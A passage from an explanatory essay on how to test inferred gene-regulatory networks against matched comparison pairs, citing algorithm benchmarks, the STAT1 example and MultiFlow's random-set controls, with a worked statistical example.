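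Neuroscientists can run such experiments with optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off. Lueckmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sourmpis and colleagues, which found that models built with biological information handled such interventions better than generic recurrent networks. This result supports the biologically informed models as a group but does not confirm each of their connections.

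Geneticists can often use existing experiments, as Kendiukhov did when comparing attention with gene suppression data. *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* scored several algorithms in a similar way on 40 selected genes. The simplest algorithm, which ranks edges by the difference in a gene's average activity, did best. Two others also did relatively well, while the rest were closer to random guessing. The simplest algorithm had an advantage because the scores were also based on changes in gene activity.

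The same study shows why a well-known example can mislead. Most of the algorithms recovered known targets of STAT1, a well-studied regulator with strong effects in this experiment, so a paper that reported only STAT1 could have made most of them look successful. But the algorithms largely disagreed about the network as a whole. The two most similar lists shared only 28% of their combined edges, and none overlapped much with the CollecTRI database.

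*MultiFlow*, which predicts how cells respond when a regulator is disabled, shows how to build a comparison group for a model's predictions. Its developers listed stretches of DNA that appeared in the model's network only after a regulator was disabled, and checked them against measured binding sites for that regulator. They chose one reference dataset per regulator in advance and compared the overlap with that of 99,999 random sets of DNA stretches, matched to the model's in chromosome, width and accessibility. This check still relies on existing data, but researchers could choose pairs for a new experiment just as carefully.

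For gene links, the comparison pairs should have the same regulators as the proposed edges, and target genes with similar activity and variance. Suppose a map proposes 1,000 new edges, and researchers test 60 chosen at random and find that 24 respond (40%). If 18 of 60 matched pairs also respond (30%), most of the map's success comes from choosing responsive genes. Comparing the map only with arbitrary pairs, of which 3% might respond, would hide this and make the map look excellent.

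The remaining difference of 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 9 points. Detecting a true difference of this size with 80% probability would take about 350 pairs of each kind. Testing that many is feasible when suppressing one regulator tests all its proposed targets at once, although targets that share a regulator are not fully independent tests.

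Even if the edges show no clear advantage over the matched pairs, researchers can use the experiment to estimate how many of all 1,000 edges would respond, including the untested ones. If 24 of 60 randomly chosen edges respond, about 400 of the 1,000 should, directly or through other genes, with a plausible range of roughly 290 to 530. This estimate requires the edges to be chosen at random. If the researchers had tested the 60 edges they found most plausible, they could infer little about the other 940 from the same 24 confirmations.
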